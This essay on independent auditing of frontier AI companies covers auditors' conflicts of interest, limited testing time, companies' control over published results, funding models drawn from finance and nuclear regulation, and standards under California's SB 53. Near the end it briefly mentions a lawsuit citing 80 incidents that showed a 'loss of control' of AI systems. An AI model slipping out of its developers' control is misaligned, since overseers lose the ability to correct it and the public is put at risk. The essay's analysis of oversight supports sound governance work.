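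AI auditors are in a somewhat different position from those in Gujarat. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it says companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have partners, close friends or other close personal ties at the companies. Experts without such connections would be hard to find because the field has only a few dozen organisations.

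Access can therefore give a company leverage over an auditor, as a fee would. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite METR back. The company can also set the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five working days but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

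Control over publication varies between agreements, even for the same auditor. The four companies in METR's spring assessment could not veto its public report. But in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a later test of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. A reader who sees only the results can't tell which of these rules applied, so disclosing the terms is nearly as important as the terms themselves.

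Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, staff would wait before moving between auditor and client, and no client would provide more than a set share of an auditor's income, typically 10% or 15% in other fields. They admit such a limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few leading companies to audit. They also want researchers to find a way to pay auditors that doesn't make them depend on the client.

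Nuclear regulation suggests one way to keep auditors independent of the companies that fund them. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees that operators must pay, but an operator can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, which a public body would use to hire auditors and assign them. This would copy the main features of the Gujarat experiment and would not need any advance in the science of testing models.

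*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested a complaint similar to one that some AI companies may make, that tougher inspections would slow them down without making anyone safer. It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% more. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

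Because the agency chose inspection sites at random, the inspections probably caused the difference. But the inspectors checked for familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines, against rules they could enforce with fines, and injuries are common enough to count. The study is therefore better evidence for inspecting an AI company's security and incident handling than for inspecting what its model might do.

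### What standard the auditor applies

AI auditors often have to work out what to compare a company with, whereas California's workplace inspectors had a written rule for each hazard. Brundage and colleagues write that there is still no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

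As signed, the law did not require an outside audit, but it gave an auditor something to check. She could compare the framework with the company's records, and the incidents it had reported with those in its internal log. But the law lets the company decide most of what the framework says. A promise to test models every week is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate testing", so an auditor who judges companies against their own frameworks may write a worse report about the more careful company.

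The White House accord of September gives auditors even less of a standard to apply. Its signatories pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, to check whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company can meet that pledge with an investigation of any length, by an auditor it chooses. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, but as NPR describes the pledge, a much narrower programme could too.

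California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches a judgment, it could help establish what a careful developer should have done. But courts work slowly and rule on particular past events, so auditors can't rely on them to settle, before the next training run, what a company has to show.

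A regulator could write some of those requirements now, because the easiest ones to specify concern the company's own practices. It could require a tested way to stop every running agent, a complete record of severe alerts, and a right for any employee to speak privately to the auditor. An auditor could check all of these within weeks, and a company could not pass by weakening its own commitments.
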